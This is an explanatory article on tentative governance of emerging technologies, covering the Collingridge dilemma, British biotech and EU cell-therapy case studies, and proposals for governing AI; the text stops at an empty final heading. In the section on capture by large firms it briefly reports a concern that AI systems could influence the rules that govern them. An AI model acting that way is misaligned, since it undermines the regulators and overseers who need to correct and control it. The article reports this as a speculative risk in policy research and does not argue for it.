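# Tentative governance of emerging technologies and its use in regulating AI

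## What tentative governance means and why it was proposed

Tentative governance is the steering of a new technology through provisional measures that people can revise and expect to learn from. The idea comes from innovation studies, the branch of social science that studies how technologies develop and spread. The University of Twente in the Netherlands made it the theme of a conference in 2010. Kuhlmann, Stegmaier and Konrad (2019) set it out in *The tentative governance of emerging science and technology*, the introduction to a special section of the journal *Research Policy*. They had in mind emerging technologies, which are new and fast-growing and whose uses, benefits and risks are still uncertain. Artificial intelligence fits that description, and a few AI policy researchers have since used the concept.

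### The Collingridge dilemma

To stop a technology from doing harm, a society has to know what the harm will be and be able to change the technology in time. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that these two conditions rarely hold at once. Early on, too little is known about the harmful consequences to justify intervening, but by the time they are clear, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

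Croy (1996) retells Collingridge's own example, the car, in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908, the design and use of cars would have been easy to change, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the problems with leaded petrol. These harms are now well known, but changing how cars are designed and used has become very hard.

A technology's effects are hard to predict early on because they depend on what people do with it. They show up only once products are on sale and people have changed their habits around them. By then the technology is hard to change, because firms and users have a stake in keeping things as they are and other technologies depend on it.

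Collingridge gave up on prediction and looked for decisions that are easy to correct because people can find a mistake quickly and cheaply, and undo it at little expense. In practice, that meant keeping several technical options open and distrusting projects with long lead times, very large units, high capital costs or specialised infrastructure. Tentative governance resembles this advice.

Croy found a flaw in Collingridge's argument. Flexibility costs money, as Collingridge admitted, and a planner who cannot foresee the harms cannot tell how much flexibility is worth paying for. Nobody in 1908 could have estimated the cost of a programme to monitor air pollution from cars, because neither the foresight nor the instruments existed. Croy concluded that harms can be predicted to varying degrees, and that developers should keep some correctable options among the alternatives without insisting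 that every option be correctable. Anyone who writes a review date into a rule faces the same difficulty, because they have to guess now which measurements the reviewers will need.

The dilemma is also less severe in practice than in theory. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, many new technologies cause harm in old and well-understood ways, such as through exhaust gases or chemical waste, which regulators can address even when the technology itself is unfamiliar. Control has worked less well where scientists discovered a new mechanism of harm late, where the harm depended mostly on how people responded to the technology, or where one name covered a range of loosely related activities. The article lists artificial intelligence as an example of the last case.

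### What genetically modified crops and nuclear power taught

Kuhlmann and colleagues acknowledge that uncertainty is not unique to emerging technologies. But they argue that people in industry, government and society at large now expect to be surprised, largely because of what happened with earlier technologies such as genetically modified organisms and nuclear power.

*Engaging Nanotechnologies* (Macnaghten, 2009) says the British state failed spectacularly to anticipate the political controversy over genetically modified food and crops in the late 1990s. A series of influential policy reports then called for the public to have a say earlier. Scholars still disagree about what caused the controversy. *Beyond the Limits to Governance* (Lyall and Tait, 2019) cites the view that an alliance of pressure groups produced the backlash through a well-organised campaign, and that more dialogue between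 scientists and citizens would not have prevented it. On either account, the public's reaction surprised officials. Policymakers in the United States seem to have recognised the importance of public reaction by the time they set up their nanotechnology programme. *Governing with ambivalence* (Fisher, 2019) traces the programme's requirement to build societal considerations into research to a heightened awareness that public attitudes, research directions and the path of the technology might all affect one another.

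Collingridge saw his dilemma most strongly in nuclear power. Reactors have nearly every feature that makes a decision hard to reverse. He also described a trap in energy planning, the "hedging circle," in which planners forecast generous growth in demand and build for it, consumers adjust to the extra supply, and the forecast seems to come true.

The safety record since then complicates the lesson. *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts a single large commercial reactor failure in the United States, at Three Mile Island in 1979, with a projected death toll of zero. Chernobyl caused about 35 early deaths, with some 4,000 more projected from cancer. The article attributes the generally good record to layers of precaution in equipment, training and operating routines, backed by wide agreement that strict control was necessary. This approach was quite different from provisional, revisable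 rule-making, so although nuclear power shows the danger of commitments that are hard to undo, it gives little support for making every rule temporary.

### The definition

Kuhlmann and colleagues call governance tentative when public and private actors design their interventions as a dynamic process that is "prudent and preliminary rather than assertive and persistent". Such governance typically aims at "creating spaces for probing and learning instead of stipulating definitive ...".

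Hopkins, Crane and colleagues (2019) quote a longer version of the definition in *Moving from non-interventionism to industrial strategy*, another paper in the special section. In this version, "prudent" covers trial and error and learning processes in general, while "preliminary" covers such things as a time limit. Governance may be designed as tentative or may simply evolve that way. This loosens the definition a good deal, since a policy that nobody planned as an experiment might still qualify.

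Suppose a town council has to decide how to regulate delivery drones. A tentative approach would be to give one firm a two-year permit for thirty drones, require it to hand over its records of noise and near-misses, and hold a review in month twenty to decide whether to extend the permit, change it or let it lapse. A less tentative approach would be to pass a permanent bylaw with fixed flight corridors and a fixed noise limit, and set a target for the share of parcels that should travel by air by a certain year. Both approaches bind the firm while they are in force, but the first makes it easier for the council to change the rules later and collects the information it would need to do so.

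Political scientists use "governance" to mean steering by networks of public and private bodies rather than by government orders alone. *Publication Tentative Governance of Emerging Science and Technology* (2019), the notice announcing the special section, lists industry and civil society organisations alongside public policy as places where people try to govern a new technology. In the drone case, an insurer might offer cover for only one year at a time, the firm might keep to rural routes at first, and residents might run their own noise survey. All of these are tentative governance, and none of them needs a law. But only the state can legislate and punish, as Hopkins and colleagues point out, or shift money and risk across a whole economy.

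### Definitive governance and the balancing act

The opposite of tentative governance is definitive governance, which relies on fixed goals and lasting rules. Hopkins and colleagues describe it as more prescriptive and persistent, with policy following a decisive path towards a specific objective.

The special section's main finding, according to Kuhlmann and colleagues, is that emerging technologies do call for rather tentative approaches, but often in combination with more definitive ones. They describe getting the mixture right as "a balancing act", which involves weighing flexibility against stability and deciding which options to keep open and which to close. The special section does not support treating tentative governance as new or good and definitive governance as old or bad.

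One reason for mixing the two is that the investors and firms who pay for the technology want to know the rules in advance, which lawyers call legal certainty. Lyall and Tait, drawing on the introduction, note that industries have often welcomed collaboration with regulators for the stability and protection of property that regulation can bring. Tentative arrangements also tend to "operate in the shadow of hierarchy", meaning that people cooperate with the soft measure partly because a government could impose a hard one. The council's drone permit may run for only two years, but the fine for flying over a school can be fixed and permanent, which probably makes the trial safer.

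A single policy can also mix tentative and definitive modes. Hopkins and colleagues give the example of a scheme that is definitive in its targeting, because it has very clear goals and supports a specific group of firms, but tentative in its commitment, because it has little money and a short life.

The finding rests on four case papers written with the concept already in mind. They are decent evidence that mixtures are common, but weaker evidence that mixtures work better than the alternatives, because showing that would require some comparison with purer cases. Lyall and Tait add that the observation is not especially novel, since political scientists had already described how the old instruments of government mix and compete with newer forms of governance.

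Kuhlmann and colleagues suggest that a definitive initiative may turn out tentative in practice, and that a deliberately tentative one may develop in a way that pushes the main actors into tough top-down decisions. The British cases that Hopkins and colleagues studied show both kinds of change. The state founded the biotech firm Celltech in 1980 and had sold all its shares by 1986, but it committed more and more money to tax reliefs for investors, partly because the financial industry had come to depend on them.

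The same could happen with the drone permit. By month twenty the firm may have built landing pads and hired fifty people, and pharmacies may have closed their delivery desks. The council would still have the legal right to say no, but could hardly use it. This is a small-scale version of Collingridge's problem, arising within the measure meant to avoid it. A permanent bylaw can also weaken in practice if the council grants so many exemptions that the noise limit has little effect.

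### Neighbouring ideas

Several other approaches to new technology overlap with this one, and writers do not always keep them apart.

Anticipatory governance explores a range of possible futures in advance so that decision-makers are less surprised by what happens. Tentative governance relies more on taking limited action and learning from the result. The two can go together, and Fisher calls the American nanotechnology requirement both experimental and anticipatory.

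Responsible innovation is a broader concept than tentative governance and has more moral content. Genus and Stirling list four aims its proponents set for research: anticipating impacts, deliberating with the public, reflecting on its own purposes and responding to what it learns. The last aim is close to tentative governance. But Kuhlmann and colleagues meant their concept to be "neutral in normative terms", so a policy can count as tentative even if its purpose is not admirable or the public had no part in it.

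Plain delay means putting off the decision without arranging to learn anything in the meantime. If the council bans drones for two years and runs no trial, it will know little more about local noise than when it started. If it waits while the firm flies anyway, it risks losing control over regulation, which Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) says happens to those who wait to see the consequences. A pause can still be tentative if somebody uses it to learn. In the 1970s, biologists halted early experiments in recombinant DNA, the splicing of genetic material from different organisms, while experts assessed the danger, and then resumed under stricter laboratory rules.

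The theory most similar to tentative governance is probably experimentalist governance, which Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin developed for the European Union. Fossum cites their description of it as a "recursive process of provisional goal-setting and revision", in which people learn by comparing how different places pursue the same goal. Tentative governance doesn't require such a comparison, so a single town can practice it with a single permit.

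### A way of describing policies

Kuhlmann and colleagues call their concept a heuristic, meaning a rough aid for observing and classifying policies. An observer can use it to say that one policy is more tentative than another, or that a policy has become less tentative since its launch. It contains no rule for when to revise a policy, and the council can't use it to determine whether two years is the right length for a permit, how many near-misses should end the trial, or who should decide.

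Lyall and Tait object to this. They doubt that neutrality is possible when the politics are heated, and they think policymakers need guidance on how to move on from the tentative stage. They prefer what they call adaptive governance, a more controlled approach in which regulators keep adjusting to new evidence about benefits and risks as a technology moves from research towards the market. Their criticism is fair if tentative governance is meant to be a policy tool, because regulators who use it have to set their own timetable. The concept doesn't need a timetable if it is used only as a vocabulary for comparing policies.

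The concept also grew out of work on a wider range of technologies than its association with nanotechnology and synthetic biology suggests. Of the four case papers, only Fisher's is about nanotechnology, and none is mainly about synthetic biology. *Tentative governing of fuel cell innovation in a dynamic network of expectations* (Budde and Konrad, 2019) follows German fuel cell policy from 1994 to 2011. Hopkins and colleagues wrote about the financing of British biotech firms, and Lyall and Tait about the life sciences in Britain and the European Union, including cell therapies and biofuels. In the fuel cell and biotech finance papers, the governments were mainly trying to support a technology, so they had to revise subsidies or tax breaks rather than safety rules.

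## What the 2019 case studies found

The four case papers are qualitative studies, mostly of British and European policy. They can show how a policy changed over the years and, often, who pushed for the change, but none compares the policy's results with those of a more definitive alternative.

### Social research inside the US nanotechnology programme

In December 2003 the United States enacted the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which authorised $3.7 billion of research spending over four years. The Act also required the programme to integrate research on societal, ethical and environmental concerns with the technical work. Fisher's paper, *Governing with ambivalence*, examines why policymakers wanted this integration. Fisher and Mahajan (2006) had already examined the wording of the Act in *Contradictory intent*.

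At a congressional hearing that April, the political theorist Langdon Winner warned against copying the ethics programme of the Human Genome Project, which critics often faulted for having no way to influence policy. Congress went further in the Act, which calls for social research to be part of technical research "insofar as possible", and for citizens' panels and similar events to bring the public's views into the federal programme. Fisher and Mahajan knew of no earlier federal technology programme that had combined social and technical research in this way.

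Fisher classes the requirement as tentative governance because policymakers adopted it as a conscious experiment, to manage how public opinion, research and technology affected one another as events unfolded. The requirement also had a commercial motive. Six days after the signing, Philip Bond, an under-secretary at the Department of Commerce, said the government had to address legitimate ethical issues as soon as possible "as a business proposition".

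The same Act calls for faster deployment of nanotechnology in the private sector, but it doesn't say how to reconcile speed with reflection, who should do the reflecting, or with what authority. A House committee voted down an amendment that would have reserved at least 5% of the money for research on social and ethical implications. Fisher and Mahajan thought the Act's requirement might change how scientists develop technology or become a "sideshow", depending on how the agencies carried it out.

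The Act lists "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity" among its concerns. Fisher and Mahajan found this surprisingly specific. They could read it as either a precaution against an uncertain but extremely serious outcome or an empty concession to popular fears.

Many provisions of the Act have no expiry date, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*, although agencies' spending authorisations ended with the 2008 fiscal year. The integration clause, which began as an experiment, was still in the U.S. Code (2011) after those authorisations had ended. Fisher's paper is about the origins of the requirement, so it is better evidence of what policymakers intended than of what laboratories later did.

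### Fuel cells and shifting expectations

Governments support a new technology because of what they expect from it, and expectations change. Budde and Konrad traced what people in the German policy debate expected of fuel cells between 1994 and 2011, and checked whether policy measures referred to those expectations. High hopes for fuel cells did not produce substantial support until people had linked the technology to wider visions of the future energy system and other developments were also favourable.

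Some of those involved foresaw that enthusiasm for fuel cells might fade and made support more stable in advance. Even so, policy had to adapt when battery-electric cars began to look more promising. It is unclear whether the steadier support was good value, because the same money might have done more if spent on batteries.

### Seven dimensions

Hopkins and colleagues produced the most systematic of the four studies. They examined six kinds of policy that British governments have used since 1980 to help biotech firms developing medicines, mostly by drawing in private investment. They graded each policy on seven dimensions separately, because a policy can be flexible in one respect and rigid in another.

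| Dimension | More tentative | More definitive |
|---|---|---|
| What the policy addresses | One function, such as research or investment | Many functions at once |
| Where it is aimed | All sectors | A particular sector, technology or firm |
| How it operates | Procedures change with experience | Procedures stay fixed |
| How much it commits | Little money | A lot of money |
| When support is available | For a limited time, or reversibly | Indefinitely |
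| What its goals are | Flexible | Fixed |
| Who helps to shape it | A wide range of groups | A narrow circle |

The possible grades were tentative, more tentative than definitive, more definitive than tentative, and definitive. At least two authors considered each grade given. The grades are relative, so a policy graded "tentative" is more tentative than most of the other five, and might have received a different grade if it had been compared with other policies. The grades can therefore be used to compare the six policies, but not to compare British biotech policy with, say, German energy policy.

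The paper is inconsistent about the second dimension. One table lists broad targeting as tentative, but the next lists narrow targeting as tentative. The case analysis follows the first table, treating the founding of a single firm as definitive and a tax relief open to every sector as tentative. Either reading has some merit, since a government that supports all sectors avoids betting on one of them, but a narrow scheme has fewer beneficiaries to object when it ends. The inconsistency affects only one of the seven dimensions, but anyone applying the framework to another policy has to choose a reading first.

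### Celltech

The biotech firm Celltech shows how quickly a definitive policy can become tentative. In the late 1970s the government commissioned a report on the commercial prospects of biotechnology. The report came out in 1980 and recommended that the state help found a company to commercialise public research, because private investors seemed to be taking too little interest in the field. Margaret Thatcher's new Conservative government saw no role for the state in promoting new technologies beyond funding basic science and creating good conditions for investors. It ignored almost everything else in the report, but accepted this idea after long disputes between departments.

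The state expected to provide £2 million a year for five years. Its advisers thought this would be enough to find out whether further investment was worthwhile and whether it should be public or private. Several commercial investors then agreed to join, which cut the state's stake to 44% and put the firm under private control. The state paid its share in small amounts, partly to give the private investors more say over the company's direction. Ministers pressed the agency holding the state's shares to sell them as soon as practical, and it had sold them all by 1986.

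The state had little time to learn whether its strategy for Celltech worked, because the government had wanted to get out from the start and the company didn't settle on medicines as its business until 1985. The state's involvement had a limited budget, a fixed period and a decision at the end, as a well-designed trial would, but Hopkins and colleagues conclude that the tentative features served partly to pacify people who disagreed about the policy.

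Celltech was Britain's largest biotech firm for nearly a quarter of a century and eventually brought several medicines to market. The state also backed the Agricultural Genetics Company in 1983, but seems to have let it decline. With one success and one failure, it is hard to credit Celltech's results to its state support being provisional.

### The investor tax reliefs

The tax reliefs changed in the opposite direction. The Business Start-up Scheme of 1981 gave people tax relief on up to £20,000 a year that they invested in starting a business. Few investors were interested, so in 1983 the government relaunched it as the Business Expansion Scheme, for outside investors in risky ventures. A year later, the government had to change the rules to stop people using the relief to shelter money in safe assets such as property.

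By 1988 the scheme had brought £720 million into more than 2,500 firms. But most of the money was soon going into property again, and the government closed the scheme in 1993. The Enterprise Investment Scheme succeeded it in 1994, followed by Venture Capital Trusts in 1995. The trusts were soon making low-risk investments too, and this time the government took until 2015 to give investors stronger incentives to back "knowledge intensive" firms.

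The governments' approach was in many respects a model of tentative governance. They consulted and evaluated regularly, often changed the rules, and modified or closed failing schemes. Yet the same fault kept recurring, partly because competing political goals and lobbying by the financial services industry had led governments to reverse restrictions that could have directed the money towards high-technology firms.

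The Enterprise Investment Scheme raised only £25 million in its first two years, but more than £1 billion a year between 2010 and 2014. The tax reliefs helped biotech by making venture capital much easier to find, and one firm, British Biotechnology, had raised more than £30 million of it by 1989. But the reliefs were a relatively expensive way to create jobs. The financial industry had also grown to depend on them, and the overall commitment became hard to withdraw even though its details stayed easy to change.

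Wide consultation is one of the seven marks of a tentative policy, and here it probably helped the policy become entrenched. Hopkins and colleagues warn that openness to outside input allows established firms to strengthen their position. At the extreme, it can lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the interests of those it regulates. A scheduled review gives a government the chance to change its mind, but the policy's beneficiaries know when it is coming and can prepare.

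### What decided the mode

The other four policies were mixtures too. The LINK scheme, which began at the end of the 1980s, split the cost of joint research projects equally between industry and the state. Individual grants were small, but such support continued for decades. A technology investment fund received £20 million of public money in 2000 and got nothing more when that ran out. The government set up its successor in 2009, during the financial crisis, with £150 million and fixed targets for key sectors.

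The Catapults, a network of technology centres, began with £200 million for the first four centres. Each centre is expected to win two-thirds of its budget in open competition and can be restructured or closed after a bad evaluation. The sixth policy, a life sciences strategy with a 2017 funding deal, committed more than £400 million of state money to unusually precise goals. But when Hopkins and colleagues wrote, it was still unclear how the strategy would be led and evaluated.

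Conservative and Labour governments both used tentative and definitive governance throughout the period. The British record does not show them starting tentatively and then committing themselves once they had learned how the technology behaves. The later policies are more definitive on the whole, but Hopkins and colleagues attribute this mainly to events outside biotech, such as the 2008 financial crisis and the vote to leave the European Union. They also caution that they chose the six policies partly to illustrate a return to industrial strategy, so the trend in their grades is not independent evidence of that return.

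Another problem, which the authors acknowledge, is that policies look more tentative in retrospect than they did soon after their launch, because most governments will revise or reverse something over forty years. The study also leaves out what charities and large drug companies did.

### Rules for living cells and two reports on ethics

Lyall and Tait are more concerned with regulation than with money. They based their two case studies on documents and on years of observing, and often taking part in, consultations and advisory bodies in the life sciences.

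The first case study is about the European Union's regulation on advanced therapies, which include treatments made from cells and engineered tissue. Work on the regulation began in 2002. Officials consulted interested parties at every stage and changed the drafts in response. To leave room for new science, they confined the regulation to general principles and put the detail into separate guidelines. The European Parliament passed it in a single reading in 2007, which Lyall and Tait regard as a notable success for a tentative approach.

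Developers ran into serious difficulties when they tried to apply the regulation to actual treatments. It still required them to test products on animals first, and these tests are hard to interpret when the product consists of living human cells. The regulation also led people to expect that multinational drug companies would deliver the treatments, but those companies were reluctant to invest in something so different from their usual products. Smaller developers struggled to find a workable business model.

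Years of consultation had produced agreement on the text but had not revealed these problems, or at least had not solved them. Lyall and Tait acknowledge a former European Medicines Agency official as a source on how the regulation came about, so their account of the drafting may be a little generous. The case is also better evidence about consultation than about provisional rules, because officials revised the drafts many times before the law passed, but developers needed the requirements changed afterwards.

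The second case compares two reports by the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British body that examines ethical questions in biology and medicine. Its 2012 report on emerging biotechnologies focused on research policy, uncertainty and the public's part in decisions. Its 2011 report on biofuels dealt with both existing and future products, and gave more weight to measurable evidence. The biofuels report's first five ethical principles covered human rights, environmental sustainability, lower greenhouse gas emissions, fair reward and a fair distribution of costs and benefits. The sixth was a duty to develop biofuels that met the first five and could play a crucial role in limiting dangerous climate change, subject to considerations such as cost.

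Lyall and Tait describe the 2012 report as tentative and the 2011 report as adaptive. Both working parties consulted the public for several months and received 80 to 90 responses. Lyall and Tait attribute the difference in their conclusions to each technology's stage of development. That is plausible, but reports on different subjects can differ for many other reasons. Both reports were advisory, and they do not show any single technology moving from tentative to adaptive governance. Lyall and Tait also list the biofuels review among the initiatives they observed or joined, so they were not judging it entirely from outside.

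### Disputes that more learning will not settle

Lyall and Tait doubt whether tentative governance can stay neutral because of what they saw of public engagement, which can favour one side even when it is open to everyone. A tentative approach invites outside groups in early, when nobody knows what the technology will do. In their experience, participants are often organised campaigners with firm views, and ordinary citizens may go unheard. Early discussion can also fix a negative picture of a technology before there is much evidence either way.

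According to the 2019 case studies, consensus may also be out of reach, and governments should stop treating it as the goal. Some disputes are about values, which more evidence will not settle. People who object to genetically modified crops on principle, for example, are unlikely to change their minds after a five-year field trial with good results. This limits what tentative governance can offer, because a provisional measure is most useful when the disagreement is about facts that a trial can reveal.

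Another objection is that innovators press for clear and stable rules, because regulation in the life sciences can take more than ten years and cost more than $500 million. A company investing that much has good reason to fear a rule that could change partway through. Lyall and Tait's remaining complaint is that political scientists are already familiar with mixtures of old and new forms of governance, which makes the concept less original but no less accurate.

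In response they propose ten guidelines for engagement. These include accepting that consensus may not be possible, setting standards for evidence, and being equally sceptical of evidence from companies and from campaign groups. Another is to avoid engaging people too early, when future developments are unclear, or too late, when positions have hardened. This is sensible, but it restates Collingridge's dilemma as advice and doesn't help anyone recognise the right moment. The guidelines are also not neutral. One is to consider when it would be better to let market forces decide which products are available, and industry will probably like this more than its critics will.

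### Tentative upstream, adaptive downstream

Lyall and Tait propose changing the form of governance as a technology matures. During early scientific research, they want governance to be tentative, with experiments, reversible steps and broad discussion. Once firms are developing and selling products, they think governance should stop being tentative and become adaptive, which means regulators choose an existing set of rules to start from and adjust it as evidence comes in. Lyall and Tait expect the most conflict at the transition between the two stages.

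The history in Hopkins and colleagues' paper does not follow this sequence. The decision to found Celltech committed the state to one firm when British biotechnology had barely begun, and three decades later the Catapult centres still faced regular evaluation and possible closure. But Hopkins and colleagues describe past policy, while Lyall and Tait make recommendations. The two papers also cover different kinds of policy. A regulator eventually has to decide whether a medicine may go on sale, whereas a finance ministry can keep adjusting a tax relief for forty years.

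Even so, the British record is a reason not to rely on the stage of development alone. If a financial crisis or a strong lobby can push a government towards definitive measures at any time, the shift from tentative to adaptive governance may not happen when the evidence supports it.

The advanced therapies case does not fit the remedy neatly either. The trouble came from the choice of regulatory model, which officials made upstream, during the stage that Lyall and Tait call tentative. Lyall and Tait take the later difficulties as proof that downstream governance must be adaptive. It would be just as reasonable to conclude that officials were not tentative enough about the decision that mattered most, and should have planned from the beginning to reopen it once developers had applied the rules to living cells.

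## How researchers have applied the idea to AI, and the objections

Few researchers on AI have used the concept of tentative governance, and most of them mention it only in passing. One group cited it in a study of early AI policy documents, and another gave it a small but specific role in a proposal for governing generative AI.

### Early AI policy documents

Ulnicane, Knight and colleagues (2021) argue in *Framing governance for a contested emerging technology* that AI counts as an emerging technology, even though the name dates from the 1950s, because growth in computing power and data has only recently brought major advances. It is also contested, because people disagree about whether to welcome or fear it. The paper's literature review quotes Kuhlmann and colleagues' definition of tentative governance as one way to meet the special needs of such technologies.

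Their own study instead examined the roles that AI policy documents gave to the state and the public. They collected 49 documents published between 2016 and 2018 by governments, international organisations, think tanks, consultancies and civil society groups in Europe and the United States. They left out documents on a single sector and guidelines that dealt only with ethics. Six researchers coded the relevant passages.

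The study did not measure how tentative the documents were, so it can't show whether early AI policy was provisional or open to revision. It is relevant to one of Hopkins and colleagues' seven dimensions, the range of people who help to shape a policy. The documents generally called for a wide range. In one, an EU advisory committee complained that the "big five" technology companies controlled the vast majority of AI development. The remedy usually proposed was broad public debate and a more active state that would promote AI while guarding against its risks. However, the documents rarely defined governance and barely addressed what public engagement costs or what to do if people cannot agree. The study also covers only what organisations wrote, which may differ from what they did.

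In a companion paper, *Good governance as a response to discontents?*, Ulnicane, Eke and colleagues (2021) draw six lessons for AI policy from other emerging technologies. They mention tentative governance in one sentence, noting its emphasis on flexibility, learning and reflexivity. The lessons are mostly about purpose and participation. For example, the researchers want civil society to have a say alongside industry, and governments to judge AI by the social problems it helps to solve as well as by economic growth.

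AI ethics has borrowed heavily from medical ethics, which assumes the research is worth doing and concentrates on protecting patients. Ulnicane and colleagues doubt that this assumption holds for AI, and recommend learning from computer ethics instead. Tentative governance has a similar gap, because a city can learn from a well-run trial how to operate facial recognition safely without anyone asking whether the city should have it.

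The companion paper also found that the policy documents urged caution about regulation because the technology was poorly understood and laws might hamper innovation. They hardly ever applied the same caution to codes of ethics, which organisations were adopting enthusiastically. One review found 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines at a time when there was little new regulation, and several critics accused companies of promoting ethics to delay binding law. Uncertainty is at least as good a reason to pass a provisional law as to pass none, but many of the documents treated it as a reason to hold back.

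### A scheme for generative AI

Reuel and Undheim (2024), in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, treat tentative governance as part of a larger scheme for governing AI that produces text, images, code and other content. They describe traditional governance as slow, static and limited to a few actors, and adaptive governance as fast, dynamic and open to many. Adaptive governance comes from environmental policy, where earlier ways of managing ecosystems had failed under uncertainty.

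Lyall and Tait would switch to adaptive governance only as products approach the market. Reuel and Undheim want governance to be adaptive throughout, and reserve tentative governance for "particularly high uncertainty". In those cases, they think governments should test measures and quickly revise any that prove counterproductive.

They don't explain how a government would recognise such a case. They also say that expert knowledge of generative AI can go out of date within months, which might mean that much of the field qualifies. A government could draw the line by how confident it is in the measure. A new kind of safety test would then call for tentative governance if the government had no idea whether it would work, but a reporting rule that basically works and only needs adjusting would not.

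The scheme involves governments, industry, academia, civil society and citizens. All of them are supposed to share what works, collaborate, put lessons into practice, monitor the results, inform one another and adapt. Some tasks belong to only some of them:

| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Financing research, education and joint projects | Government, industry, civil society |
| Anticipating future problems | Government and industry, plus academia or civil society |
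| Challenging the system's shortcomings | Academia, civil society and perhaps citizens |
| Training policymakers, developers and the public | Everyone except citizens |
| Inventing technical tools and ways to reduce risk | Industry, academia |

The paper gives two versions of who anticipates and who challenges, so the wording in those rows is loose. The role it gives government is a more serious problem. Reuel and Undheim see government as a facilitator and convenor, "not as the ultimate judge", but they also want binding minimum standards and hold governments accountable for AI safety. Somebody has to decide whether a company has broken a binding standard, and it is hard to see who would do that other than a regulator or a court.

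Their most concrete example is a set of committees inside government. Permanent officials who specialise in AI would regularly invite outside experts to review technical progress and suggest changes to the rules. The original AI law would provide a shorter procedure for adopting the committees' recommendations, or set dates for revisions that the committees would lead. If a committee found in March that a compulsory safety test no longer detected a common fault, the shorter procedure might bring a better test into force by the summer, whereas a full amendment could take years.

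This is another mixture of tentative and definitive governance, since the law and the committees stay in place while individual requirements are added and removed. Reuel and Undheim suggest starting with a few pilot measures. Their evidence that adaptive governance works comes from other fields, such as public health during the Covid-19 pandemic, so the pilots would also be a first test of the scheme.

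### Similar proposals under other names

Explicit uses of the concept seem to have remained rare since 2024, but some recent proposals add to it. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) uses the word "tentative" in its everyday sense. It argues that the tools of regulation should be at least as tentative as its goals, because nobody knows how AI will affect human decision-making in the long run, or even what to compare AI with, given that human advice is often biased and wrong too. An AI regulator may have to revise its list of worries as well as its rules, whereas the town council with the delivery drones knew that it was worried about noise and near-misses.

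Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, proposes "adaptive risk management" for ministries, courts and other public bodies. Xavier does not use the term tentative governance, but the proposal includes a rule for when to revise, which Kuhlmann and colleagues left out. An agency would decide in advance which capabilities or patterns of incidents would automatically trigger stricter access controls, independent review or suspension. It would also review its arrangements on a fixed cycle, such as every three or six months, looking at incidents, near misses and updates to the AI model.

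Automatic triggers also have a political advantage. The agency makes the hard decision before anyone has much to lose, so a supplier has less opportunity to argue for an exception later. However, Xavier has not tested the framework, and somebody still has to choose the triggers.

### Capture by large firms

When a rule is revised every year, companies get repeated chances to weaken it. Large firms can afford to attend each review, while a small charity may manage only one. Ulnicane and colleagues connect this to the old social science finding that business interests tend to be better organised and better funded than the public and can take over forums meant for everyone.

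They cite the European Commission's expert group on AI as an early case. The Commission chose the group's 52 members through an open selection process, but industry representatives dominated it, and few members came from civil society and academia. Critics dismissed the ethics guidelines the group wrote as "ethics washing".

Reuel and Undheim list regulatory capture among the dangers of their scheme, but say little about how to prevent it. Most of their discussion of capture concerns the speculative possibility that AI systems will influence the rules that govern them. They offer a better answer elsewhere in the paper, suggesting that governments give independent experts money and computing power to assess the risks, perhaps through a national version of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Regulators could then check companies' claims against independent assessments and would depend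 less on companies for information, though companies could still lobby them.

Another reply is that companies lobby over permanent laws too, and benefit for longer when they win. That is true, but the power to revise a law helps only if a later government is willing to use it. British ministers revised their tax reliefs for investors many times and still gave way to the financial industry.

### Thin oversight

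Reuel and Undheim concede that their approach might leave loopholes, and that officials making quick revisions might overlook something important. They suggest that outside boards review impact assessments, and that governments schedule periods of deeper analysis and public consultation within the faster cycle.

Both remedies take time, and saving time was one of the main reasons for adopting the scheme. The delay is easier to accept if governments keep the slow reviews for rules whose failure would do serious damage. Xavier's framework could help identify those rules, because agencies using it would classify each use of AI by the type of risk, the sensitivity of the sector and whether a mistake can be reversed.

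Reuel and Undheim also recommend regulatory sandboxes, which are controlled trials that a regulator supervises. *Regulatory sandboxes for AI in the majority world* argues that a sandbox should be judged more by what policymakers learn from it than by how much innovation it encourages. The paper draws on six case studies, including sandboxes in Brazil and Colombia. Its argument suggests that oversight is too thin if officials learn nothing about the technology from a trial, because the trial has then only given the company an exemption.

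Like a permanent rule, a provisional rule needs people to enforce it, but it also needs people who can interpret the results and draft the next version. Reuel and Undheim therefore want governments to hire more AI specialists. A government that cannot hire them may be better off with a few simple rules that it can enforce.

### Experts without the public

Ulnicane (2024), in *Governance fix?*, studied the first international efforts to govern generative AI: the G7's Hiroshima process, reports by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the AI Safety Summit in Britain. A few developed countries dominated these efforts. Most of the discussion was about managing risks, and little of it was about what the technology was for. The public had a rather limited role. Ulnicane finds it paradoxical that few people have a say in governing a technology that so many use.

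Ulnicane calls this approach a "governance fix". Ulnicane's summary, *Governance fix for generative AI?* (2024), explains that the phrase is modelled on the "technological fix", the belief that engineers can solve a complicated social problem quickly and cheaply with technology. In a governance fix, experts quickly develop and implement the rules without consulting the public about the goals.

The criticism is aimed at the governance of generative AI in general, but it also applies to many tentative measures. A few officials and a software company could run a provisional, carefully evaluated trial without telling anyone else, and it would still meet Kuhlmann and colleagues' definition. Defenders can answer that the concept allows public participation, and that Hopkins and colleagues count wide involvement as a mark of a tentative policy. But the concept does not require participation, so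 it gives officials no reason to arrange it.

Participation has its own problems, as Lyall and Tait found in the life sciences. Reuel and Undheim warn that mass deliberation is costly and can end in stalemate. Schiff (2026), in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, notes concerns that most people know little about AI and that organisations may consult them only for show, which critics call "participation-washing". Ulnicane responds that governments have a special duty to make wide participation possible because a few large technology companies hold so much power.

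These positions are easier to reconcile if the public and the experts answer different questions. Suppose a welfare office tries out a system that screens benefit claims. Statisticians are better placed to estimate how many valid claims it rejects. But deciding how many wrongful rejections should end the trial is a value judgment, and people who claim benefits have at least as much right as statisticians to make it.

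### Harm that cannot be undone

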